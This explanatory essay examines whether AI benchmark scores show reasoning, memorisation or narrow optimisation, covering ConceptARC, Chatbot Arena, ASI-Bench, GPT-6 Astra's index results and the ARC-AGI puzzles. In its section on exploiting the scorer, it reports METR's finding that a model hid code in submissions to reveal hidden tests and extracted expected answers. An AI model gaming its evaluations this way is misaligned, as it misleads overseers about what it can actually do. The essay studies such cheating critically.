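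Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles and gave each one ten test grids, so that a rule that works only by luck should fail on some of them. Qwen3.5-27B got the most grids right, at 63%, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If correct answers at that 63% rate were scattered at random, a model would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles, so the models seem to have found rules that work on every grid for a fair number of puzzles. For many others, they either had a rule that works only some of the time or applied a good rule carelessly. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

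### Predicting orbits without gravity

The best evidence for interpolation comes from a small model whose training data the researchers controlled. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets to find out whether it would learn Newton's law of gravity or only what orbits look like.

They reasoned that how a system extrapolates from a little new information shows what it has learned. They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it filled in the rest. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have predicted the force easily. It didn't, although its orbit predictions were very accurate. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that this happened even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion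 tokens of training data.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which is all they needed to predict a legal move. Those that did better on such probes also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. So it matters in practice whether a network has found the law or only the regularity, even when its original predictions are equally good.

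Still, people can reason without knowing the law behind what they observe, as Johannes Kepler did when he described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained it. The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't require the underlying law, but it doesn't show that larger models, trained on physics textbooks as well as data, fail to learn such laws.

### Evidence from inside models

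Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see which method it used. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, whose results combined to give 95. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5.

The estimate is a rule of thumb. The last-digit path is a general procedure, since it works for any two numbers with those endings, and the model used the same components in other texts that involved addition without stating a sum. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This is a reason for caution about ConceptARC too. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the models' stated rules matched their answers,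 but a model could generate a rule that fits its answer without having used it.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire describe a method that separates recall from other abilities. They looked for weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) that matter for a few memorised passages but hardly at all for most text. After they removed these weights, models lost about 97% of their ability to recite passages word for word but kept nearly all their performance on logic tasks. Their arithmetic declined considerably more, which suggests that these models did sums partly by recalling stored facts.

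Mondorf and colleagues looked inside models as they worked on the new ConceptARC puzzles. The models represented puzzles similarly if the puzzles required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the scenes and rules looked quite different. They did not group puzzles mainly by concepts such as "inside and outside". Grouping by operation is too abstract to be a response to surface details, but it isn't the grouping the test's designers intended.

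The same model can therefore contain memorised passages, rules of thumb and general procedures, and use several of them on one question. It is useful to ask which of these produces most of the model's marks on a particular test, because it makes little sense to class a model that mixes them as reasoning or matching patterns in general.

### Mitchell's methods from the study of infants and animals

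Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain what they are doing. According to Quanta Magazine, she also thinks AI works through mechanisms unlike those of people, so a tester shouldn't assume that it reached a right answer the way a person would.

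Research on infants offers AI researchers a good model for testing whether an impressive result has a simpler explanation. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies who watched a puppet show about a climber preferred the character who helped it up a hill to the one who pushed it down. This looked like an early sense of right and wrong. Damian Scarf and colleagues then noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the character who had pushed it, which suggested that they were responding to the bouncing. Hamlin's team disputed this explanation, but Scarf's team had designed an experiment in which the two explanations predicted different results.

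Psychologists also separate performance, meaning what a subject does on a test, from competence, the ability behind it. A baby who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may know it is there but be unable to plan the reach. With the same distinction, researchers can credit a model with an ability that its score doesn't reflect, as Beger and colleagues did when o3 found the right rule but drew the wrong grid. Benchmarks usually have neither safeguard, because they only count correct answers.

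### Do people match patterns too?

People take shortcuts too, as defenders of AI often point out. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. This mistake doesn't show that they can't do arithmetic. Similarly, a few failures on trick questions don't show that a model can't reason, and anyone who argues that they do should first give people the same questions.

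People take shortcuts too, but we can infer human-level ability from a model's high score only if the model's shortcuts are similar to theirs, because a test designed for people guards only against the shortcuts that people take.

In the riddle study, 100 people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, the reverse of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to what a question means and models to how it looks. The conclusion about people is doubtful, because someone who took every question literally, without considering whether it contained a trick, would also do badly on the real riddles and well on the altered ones. The study does show that people and models make different mistakes, so similar overall scores could hide quite different abilities.

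Li and colleagues' paired questions are a fairer comparison, because answering every question cautiously, or every question literally, doesn't earn a good score. Most of the 2026 models scored lower than people on these questions, several by a small margin, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters.

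## Optimisation for the test

Narrow optimisation can give a model a skill that works only on the kind of question in a test. The model may then reason soundly about every question and still be much less able than its score suggests. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of crossword clues. If the model only memorised the answers, it will fail on tomorrow's crossword, whereas a model that became skilled at crosswords will solve it but may be no better than before at explaining a joke, although jokes also depend on wordplay.

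A held-out set therefore reveals memorisation but not narrow optimisation. Either a narrow or a broad skill would raise scores on unseen questions of the same kind, as Olmo 3's scores rose on the other half of MuSR. Only testing on other kinds of task can show which skill a model has gained.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) quote his remark in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, along with the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

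Models with higher benchmark scores tend to have more of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This correlation can hold well while developers ignore the benchmark. Once they work on the score directly, they may raise it through a narrow skill, a lucky run or a fault in the marking. Repeating the test removes gains from luck, and repairing the marking removes gains from its faults, but neither removes gains from a narrow skill.

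### Training data that resemble the test

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers can't memorise the test, because it consists of whatever users ask. Singh and colleagues investigated whether developers could still train for it. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

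Researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. Each copy then answered 500 difficult Arena prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Wins against Llama on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
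|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor way to check this, because training on conversations could make a model better at every kind of conversation without teaching it the chemistry that MMLU tests. Prompts from people who don't use the site would have been a better comparison.

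Memorisation can explain only a small part of the advantage a developer gains from the site's data. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with last month's prompts mostly learns what kinds of things users ask about. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, for example, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

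*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) infers from the study that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models do long, consequential work. Singh and colleagues didn't measure persuasiveness, so this inference goes beyond their evidence. But the Arena does limit prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long tasks.

### Training on tasks that a program can mark

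A developer can train a model in ways that favour benchmark tasks without imitating any particular benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring method rates each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, for example by running code or comparing a number with the correct answer.

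Benchmark makers like such tasks for the same reason. A model trained this way therefore mostly practises the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even if nobody at the company has looked at a benchmark. It gets less practice at work that only a person can judge, such as calming an angry customer. If its skills don't transfer to that work, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness.

### Picking the best of many variants

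A developer can also raise a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. Suppose 27 versions are equally able, and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will on average be about 2.0σ above the versions' true level. The excess is 0.56σ with two versions and 1.54σ with ten, so most of it comes from the first few.

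Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the result they preferred. To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

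Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, σ is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points. That could move a model up several places. But under the usual conversion from rating points to chances of winning,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

a lead of 21 points means winning only 53% of contests.

Meta's variants presumably differed. If their true levels also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best score would be about 30 points above the average, and half of that excess would reflect a real difference between the variants. Choosing the best variant therefore also tends to find a better model, or at least one that Arena users like more. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit too, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points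 from 20 variants in another, though trying more variants should increase the gain.

Selection matters less on a long test with fixed questions. A score of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the best of 27 equally able models might score about 93%. A three-point gain can change which of two leading models ranks first, but it can't raise a weak model's score to the ceiling.

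### Prompts, reasoning time and harnesses

Developers can also adjust the prompt, the time a model spends reasoning and the harness. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices can affect scores. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields. Kimi K2.7 scored 19.7 out of 100 in its maker's harness and 27.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 40.9 to 51.6 on versions of the projects that didn't say which method to use. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

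A better harness can raise a score without being designed for the test. Anthropic didn't write Claude Code for ASI-Bench or for Kimi K2.7, so that gain probably comes from a tool that suits many kinds of work. A harness with instructions that help on only one benchmark would be optimised for the test. Researchers can check for this by running the harness unchanged on other benchmarks.

### Exploiting the scorer

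A model may also score points without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness.

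| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A better estimate would require METR to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

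OpenAI may not have intended this. Reinforcement learning with automatic marking rewards any attempt that passes, including one that passes through a loophole, so a model could learn to look for loopholes in general. METR didn't establish the cause. It notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

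### The highest ASI-Bench score, without a language model

Zhou and colleagues designed ASI-Bench to measure how well AI systems do research without guidance. Each project comes in four versions. The first gives the full method, the second only the general approach, the third only the goal and the data, and the fourth the goal and the data plus irrelevant information. They argue that better scores on ASI-Bench, especially with little guidance, are stronger evidence of progress in general intelligence than a few extra points on a conventional benchmark.

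On 4 November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI claimed in a press release that its software had scored 79.86, well above every system in the paper. Unizen AI ran the public scoring program itself, and the benchmark's organisers haven't checked the result.

| Guidance | Average of 18 systems | Best of 18 systems | Unizen AI (unofficial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 | 72.3 | 79.9 |
| General approach | 29.1 | 49.6 | 79.9 |
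| Goal and data | 26.6 | 51.6 | 79.9 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| Overall | 33.4 | 55.8 | 79.9 |

Unizen AI quotes the paper's results correctly, but its software did a different task from the 18 systems. Those systems received the projects at test time and had to work out what to do, whereas Unizen AI's developers wrote a separate program for each project in advance, using techniques such as physics solvers and exact algebra. The software uses no language model when it runs, and the company estimates that the whole benchmark cost $0.20 to run on a laptop.

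The developers also used the public versions of the projects, whose reference answers anyone can read. The organisers keep a private set, but Unizen AI declined to submit its software's outputs for official scoring, citing its intellectual property. Without that check, nobody outside the company can tell how far the programs depend on the published answers. The programs might have a narrow skill that works on new data for the same 60 projects, or they might fail on that data because the developers tuned them to the public data.

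Unizen AI's software never reads the guidance, and the company itself attributes the nearly constant scores to this design. The small drop from full to minimal guidance therefore doesn't suggest independence, though it would in a system that reads the guidance.

If the score is accurate, software with no general ability can beat every system in the paper on a test of general research ability. The software would fail on a 61st project until someone wrote another program. As with Deep Blue, most of the intelligence behind the result came from the builders. This doesn't discredit the language models' scores, since each came from one model attempting all 60 projects. But an ASI-Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer prepared for the test.

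### GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains

Unizen AI's programs are clearly not a general system, but a language model that improves on some tests and declines on others is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Live Science reports that on launch day both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis described this at the time as "similar performance", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

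The totals were equal, but results on individual tests changed considerably. According to TNW, Astra gained about 80 rating points on long office projects and lost about as many on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. It also did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

On 4 September, the day after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, from its index and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers. It replaced two more tests within days, according to its notes on version 4.3.

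| Index version | Astra's lead over Sol | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (at launch) | 0 points | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 points | 40% |
| 4.3 | 6 points (53 to 47) | 45% |

If version 4.3 is a simple weighted average, two measures account for about 4 of the 6 points. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands and has a weight of 10%. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test, a measure with a weight of 5%, fell from 92% to 51%. Version 4.3 also dropped the banking test, on which Astra had declined. Artificial Analysis says it had planned these changes for months, so there is no reason to think it made them to help Astra. But whether Astra appears to have improved depends on which tests are included.

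Astra improved on several tests with private questions, according to Artificial Analysis's figures of 9 September. It rose from 60% to 69% on business workflows, gained 4 points in factual accuracy, and gained about 90 rating points on long office projects, which on the usual scale would mean winning about 63% of comparisons with Sol. Several of its declines were on public tests. If OpenAI had trained Astra on published questions, as some critics suspect, we would expect its gains to be mostly on public tests. The results are therefore good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence against narrow optimisation, because developers can train for a known kind of task without seeing the private questions.

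Training on tasks that a program can mark explains some of the pattern. Astra improved greatly at terminal work, and on long office projects its analysis improved while its presentation got worse. But such training does not explain why Astra's score fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a programming test. Astra may have lost on the 44-occupation test simply because it stopped too early on work it could have done better. It took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

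By late November, Artificial Analysis had revised the tests in its index again and gave Astra 57. That score isn't comparable with the earlier 61 or 53, so it doesn't show whether Astra got better or worse.

### Revised launch figures and "benchmaxxing"

OpenAI also changed its figures for Astra after first publishing them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch post.

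| Figure | First version, 3 September | Later that afternoon | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the study of benchmark saturation, and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", by which they mean rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

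OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model version, harness and marking set-up often change in the last days before a launch.

The archived copies don't show that OpenAI re-ran tests until it liked the results. Some changes favoured its competitors, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test, and OpenAI reversed several changes that had favoured Astra. But according to the launch post, each score is the maximum at any effort level. This is a form of selection, and readers can't correct for it unless they know how many settings and runs OpenAI tried. Reuel and Hardy's complaint about missing details is therefore better supported than their suspicion about motive. Whatever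 the motive, the revisions are too small to account for most of Astra's larger gains.

### Whether trained skills spread

Training for one test can improve performance on others, as when Olmo 3's training on MBPP duplicates also raised its HumanEval score. But both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so the skill only had to transfer to a similar task.

ASI-Bench gives broader evidence because its projects span fields from astronomy to robotics. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-5.6 Sol for it, since METR had already evaluated the model in June 2026, two months before the benchmark appeared. Sol still scored 51.6 when given only each project's goal and data. Some of the underlying research may have been in its training data, and OpenAI may have trained it on other research tasks, but skills confined to earlier benchmarks would probably not have produced this score.

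In the same results, the average score fell by 21.8 points when the systems lost the step-by-step instructions but still knew the general approach, and by only another 2.5 points when they lost the approach as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method. Their skill at following detailed instructions seems to generalise more widely than their skill at working out the details themselves.

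Defenders of AI also point out that people train for exams, and nobody says a student who practised on past papers has no ability. This is a good reply to anyone who treats all preparation as cheating. But an employer can assume that the student has ordinary abilities the exam doesn't test, which nobody can assume of a model. Even for people, coaching can raise marks more than it raises understanding, so a sensible examiner would change the type of question as well as the numbers in it.

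A developer could directly measure how far a skill spreads by training two copies of a model for the same time, only one of them on data aimed at a programming benchmark, and then testing both on tasks progressively less like the benchmark. These might be new problems in the same format, faults in a company's private code, designing a system for a client whose requirements keep changing, and finally a contract dispute. If the benchmark-focused training produced only a narrow skill, that copy's advantage would vanish after the first step or two, whereas an advantage from a broad ability would shrink slowly. Singh and colleagues' experiment has this design, but it goes straight from Arena prompts to academic multiple-choice questions.

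Outsiders can't train such copies, but they can compare successive models on an old benchmark and on a different kind of benchmark written after the newer model's release. Suppose the older model scores 50% on both, and the newer model scores 75% on the old benchmark. If the newer model scored about 72% on the new benchmark, that would suggest that most of its improvement carried over, while 53% would suggest that most of it was specific to the old benchmark. The new benchmark's creators would have to keep the questions private until both models had taken the test, and decide in advance which harness to use and how many attempts to count.

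## ARC-AGI: tests built from unfamiliar puzzles

Developers can't train a model for a test if every question needs a skill that nobody has practised. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks (ARC is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) around this idea. The first two versions consist of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, and the third of games without instructions. The best AI systems have now scored above 90% on all three.

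### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a system's skill at a task depends on what its builders put into it and how much it has practised. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can give the system any level of skill, and a high score then hides how badly it copes with anything new. For this reason, Chollet thinks people are right to stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine can do it, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program. He concludes that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new tasks.

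Chollet expressed this as a formula. In lighter notation than his, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

P is priors, how much of the solution the system contained before it began to practise. E is experience, the amount of useful information it took in while practising. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the practice examples don't reveal. All three are measured against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The sum covers the courses of practice that would bring the system to a required level of skill, each weighted by its probability p. The value placed on reaching that level is w.

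Suppose two systems get the same score on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.1, its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 2. If the second needs experience of 5.8, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 5.8), or 0.1. By this measure, the first system is twenty times as intelligent as the second, even though their scores are the same.

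As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, and people disagree about whether they capture intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. On that view, a good ARC score is some evidence of intelligence, but a system that scores poorly might still be intelligent in other ways.

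The benchmark tries to control the three quantities instead of measuring them. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another, so people and machines should start with similar priors. Each puzzle has only a few examples, which limits experience, and its own rule, which keeps generalisation difficulty high. Limiting the examples works less well for a language model, because it has already been trained on other data. If that data included a million similar puzzles, the model acquired the skill before the test.

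### A worked puzzle

In this made-up puzzle, 0 is an empty cell and the other numbers stand for colours. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to the test grid.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
in        out         in        out         in        out
2 2 2 0   2 2 2 0     2 2 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 4 0 3      ?
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 0 2   0 0 0 0     4 4 0 3
0 3 0 4   0 0 0 0     3 3 0 2   3 3 0 0     0 4 0 0
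0 3 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 3 0 0   0 3 0 0     2 0 0 3
```

After the first example, the rule might be to keep colour 2, to keep the most common colour or to keep the largest object. The second example removes colour 2, which fills four cells, and keeps colour 3, which fills only three. The colour 2 cells form two separate pairs, while the colour 3 cells all touch, so only the largest-object rule fits both examples. The largest object in the test grid is the four-cell shape of colour 4, so the answer keeps that shape and empties every other cell.

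A solver can occasionally get the right grid from a wrong rule, as Beger and colleagues found with similar puzzles, but lucky guesses are rare because every cell must be correct.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the first reasoning models

The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, has grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the latest version. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, language models grew much larger but didn't get much better at ARC. The best 2024 competition result in the paper was 53.5%, from a system that used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

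On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The model scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public practice set, so its training included puzzles in the same format.

Memorisation is still a poor explanation of the jump. Earlier models could have memorised the public puzzles too, and models that answer without reasoning first were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning during the test seems to have given o3 some ability to work out rules it had not met before, which is how ARC Prize interprets the result. But OpenAI had also trained o3 to reason, and that training may have included ARC puzzles.

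### ARC-AGI-2 and a model that knew the colours

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder, for example by combining several in one puzzle. People now needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task could be solved by at least some people without any training. The average test-taker solved about 60% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

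That spring, o3 scored about 3%. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq had also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with a harness that costs about $30 per puzzle. According to The Decoder, the model writes a program for each puzzle, and the harness runs it, checks it and has the errors fixed. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions at very little cost, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

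Models could not have memorised the hidden puzzles used for these scores, but developers may have trained them on very similar ones. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC files contain only numbers, which ARC displays as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this colour scheme, so the model had evidently recognised the format from its training data.

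This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but only weak evidence that it had been trained to solve the puzzles. The colour code appears in a lot of public software, so a model could learn it without solving any puzzles. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether developers targeted the test or how much any familiarity helped.

ARC Prize explains how a developer could target the test. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that most of the hidden ones would resemble something the model has practised. This would be narrow optimisation, and keeping a set of similar puzzles private can't prevent it. ARC Prize concluded that future hidden tasks should differ in kind from anything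 it publishes.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can click on a cell, undo a move and use up to five keys. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as arrows or keys.

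ARC Prize tried to make the games differ from one another and from existing video games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize also checked that random play would succeed on a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for tutorial levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize says "these games can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. That seems right, though a developer could still train a model on a large collection of other wordless puzzle games.

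ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how few actions they need. The score for a level is (h / a)², capped at 115%, where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. If the baseline is 30 actions, a player who takes 30 gets 100%, one who takes 60 gets 25%, and one who takes 150 gets 4%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, here 150 actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

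Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

### How people can solve 100% and average 48%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because every game could be solvable by some people even if the average tester scored well below 100%.

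ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting them for any skill, and had ten of them try each game for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) notes that they had to stop after 30 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level, so as many as eight could fail a game that was still described as solvable by humans.

The baseline also excludes people who got stuck. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when there is an even number of people. Suppose ten people try a game with a single level, and five of them finish it in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30. The three fastest players score 100%, because the score for a whole game is capped at 100%. The other two finishers score 56% and 25%, and the five who got stuck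 score zero. The average score is 38%, even though the game counts as solvable.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated its 48%, and it competes on the test, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But an average far below 100% is unsurprising given the scoring method. Alberto's statement that humans "reliably score >90%" can't be right for ordinary first-time players if OpenAI's estimate is roughly correct. Later human studies may not resolve the disagreement. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing the public games, but the analysis covers only completed games, and anyone who failed the practice game had to leave the study.

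A score of 100% therefore represents a fairly efficient player who completes every level of every game. Few people would reach it, and a model could score well below it and still beat most people. The standard was even higher at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize relaxed the baseline within a month.

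### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Under the revised scoring, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays to find out why.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right side and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

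The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In a clear case of pattern matching, GPT-5.5 assumed a game about matching keys was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves testing that theory.

Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions by acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be completed this way, but the second required the player to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus kept acting on the same theory and got no further.

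According to ARC Prize, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often identified the right one but didn't stick with it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations. ARC Prize used AI tools to find these patterns and checked them by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the official runs, so the analysis of it comes from separate runs that prompted the model to explain its reasoning.

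### Two settings and a dispute about memory

Three months later, OpenAI offered a less damaging explanation for some of this behaviour. Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which seemed oddly low for a model that had finished commercial video games. OpenAI found that the official harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

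OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. Forgetting may also explain GPT-5.5's habit of starting again with a new theory, since a player who forgets why it believed something will naturally keep reconsidering it. Nobody has published a rerun of GPT-5.5 that would test this.

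ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses. It had earlier hired researchers to build general harnesses when they could see only three of the public games, and then tested those harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Much of the skill behind the higher score evidently came from strategies that people had written into the harness.

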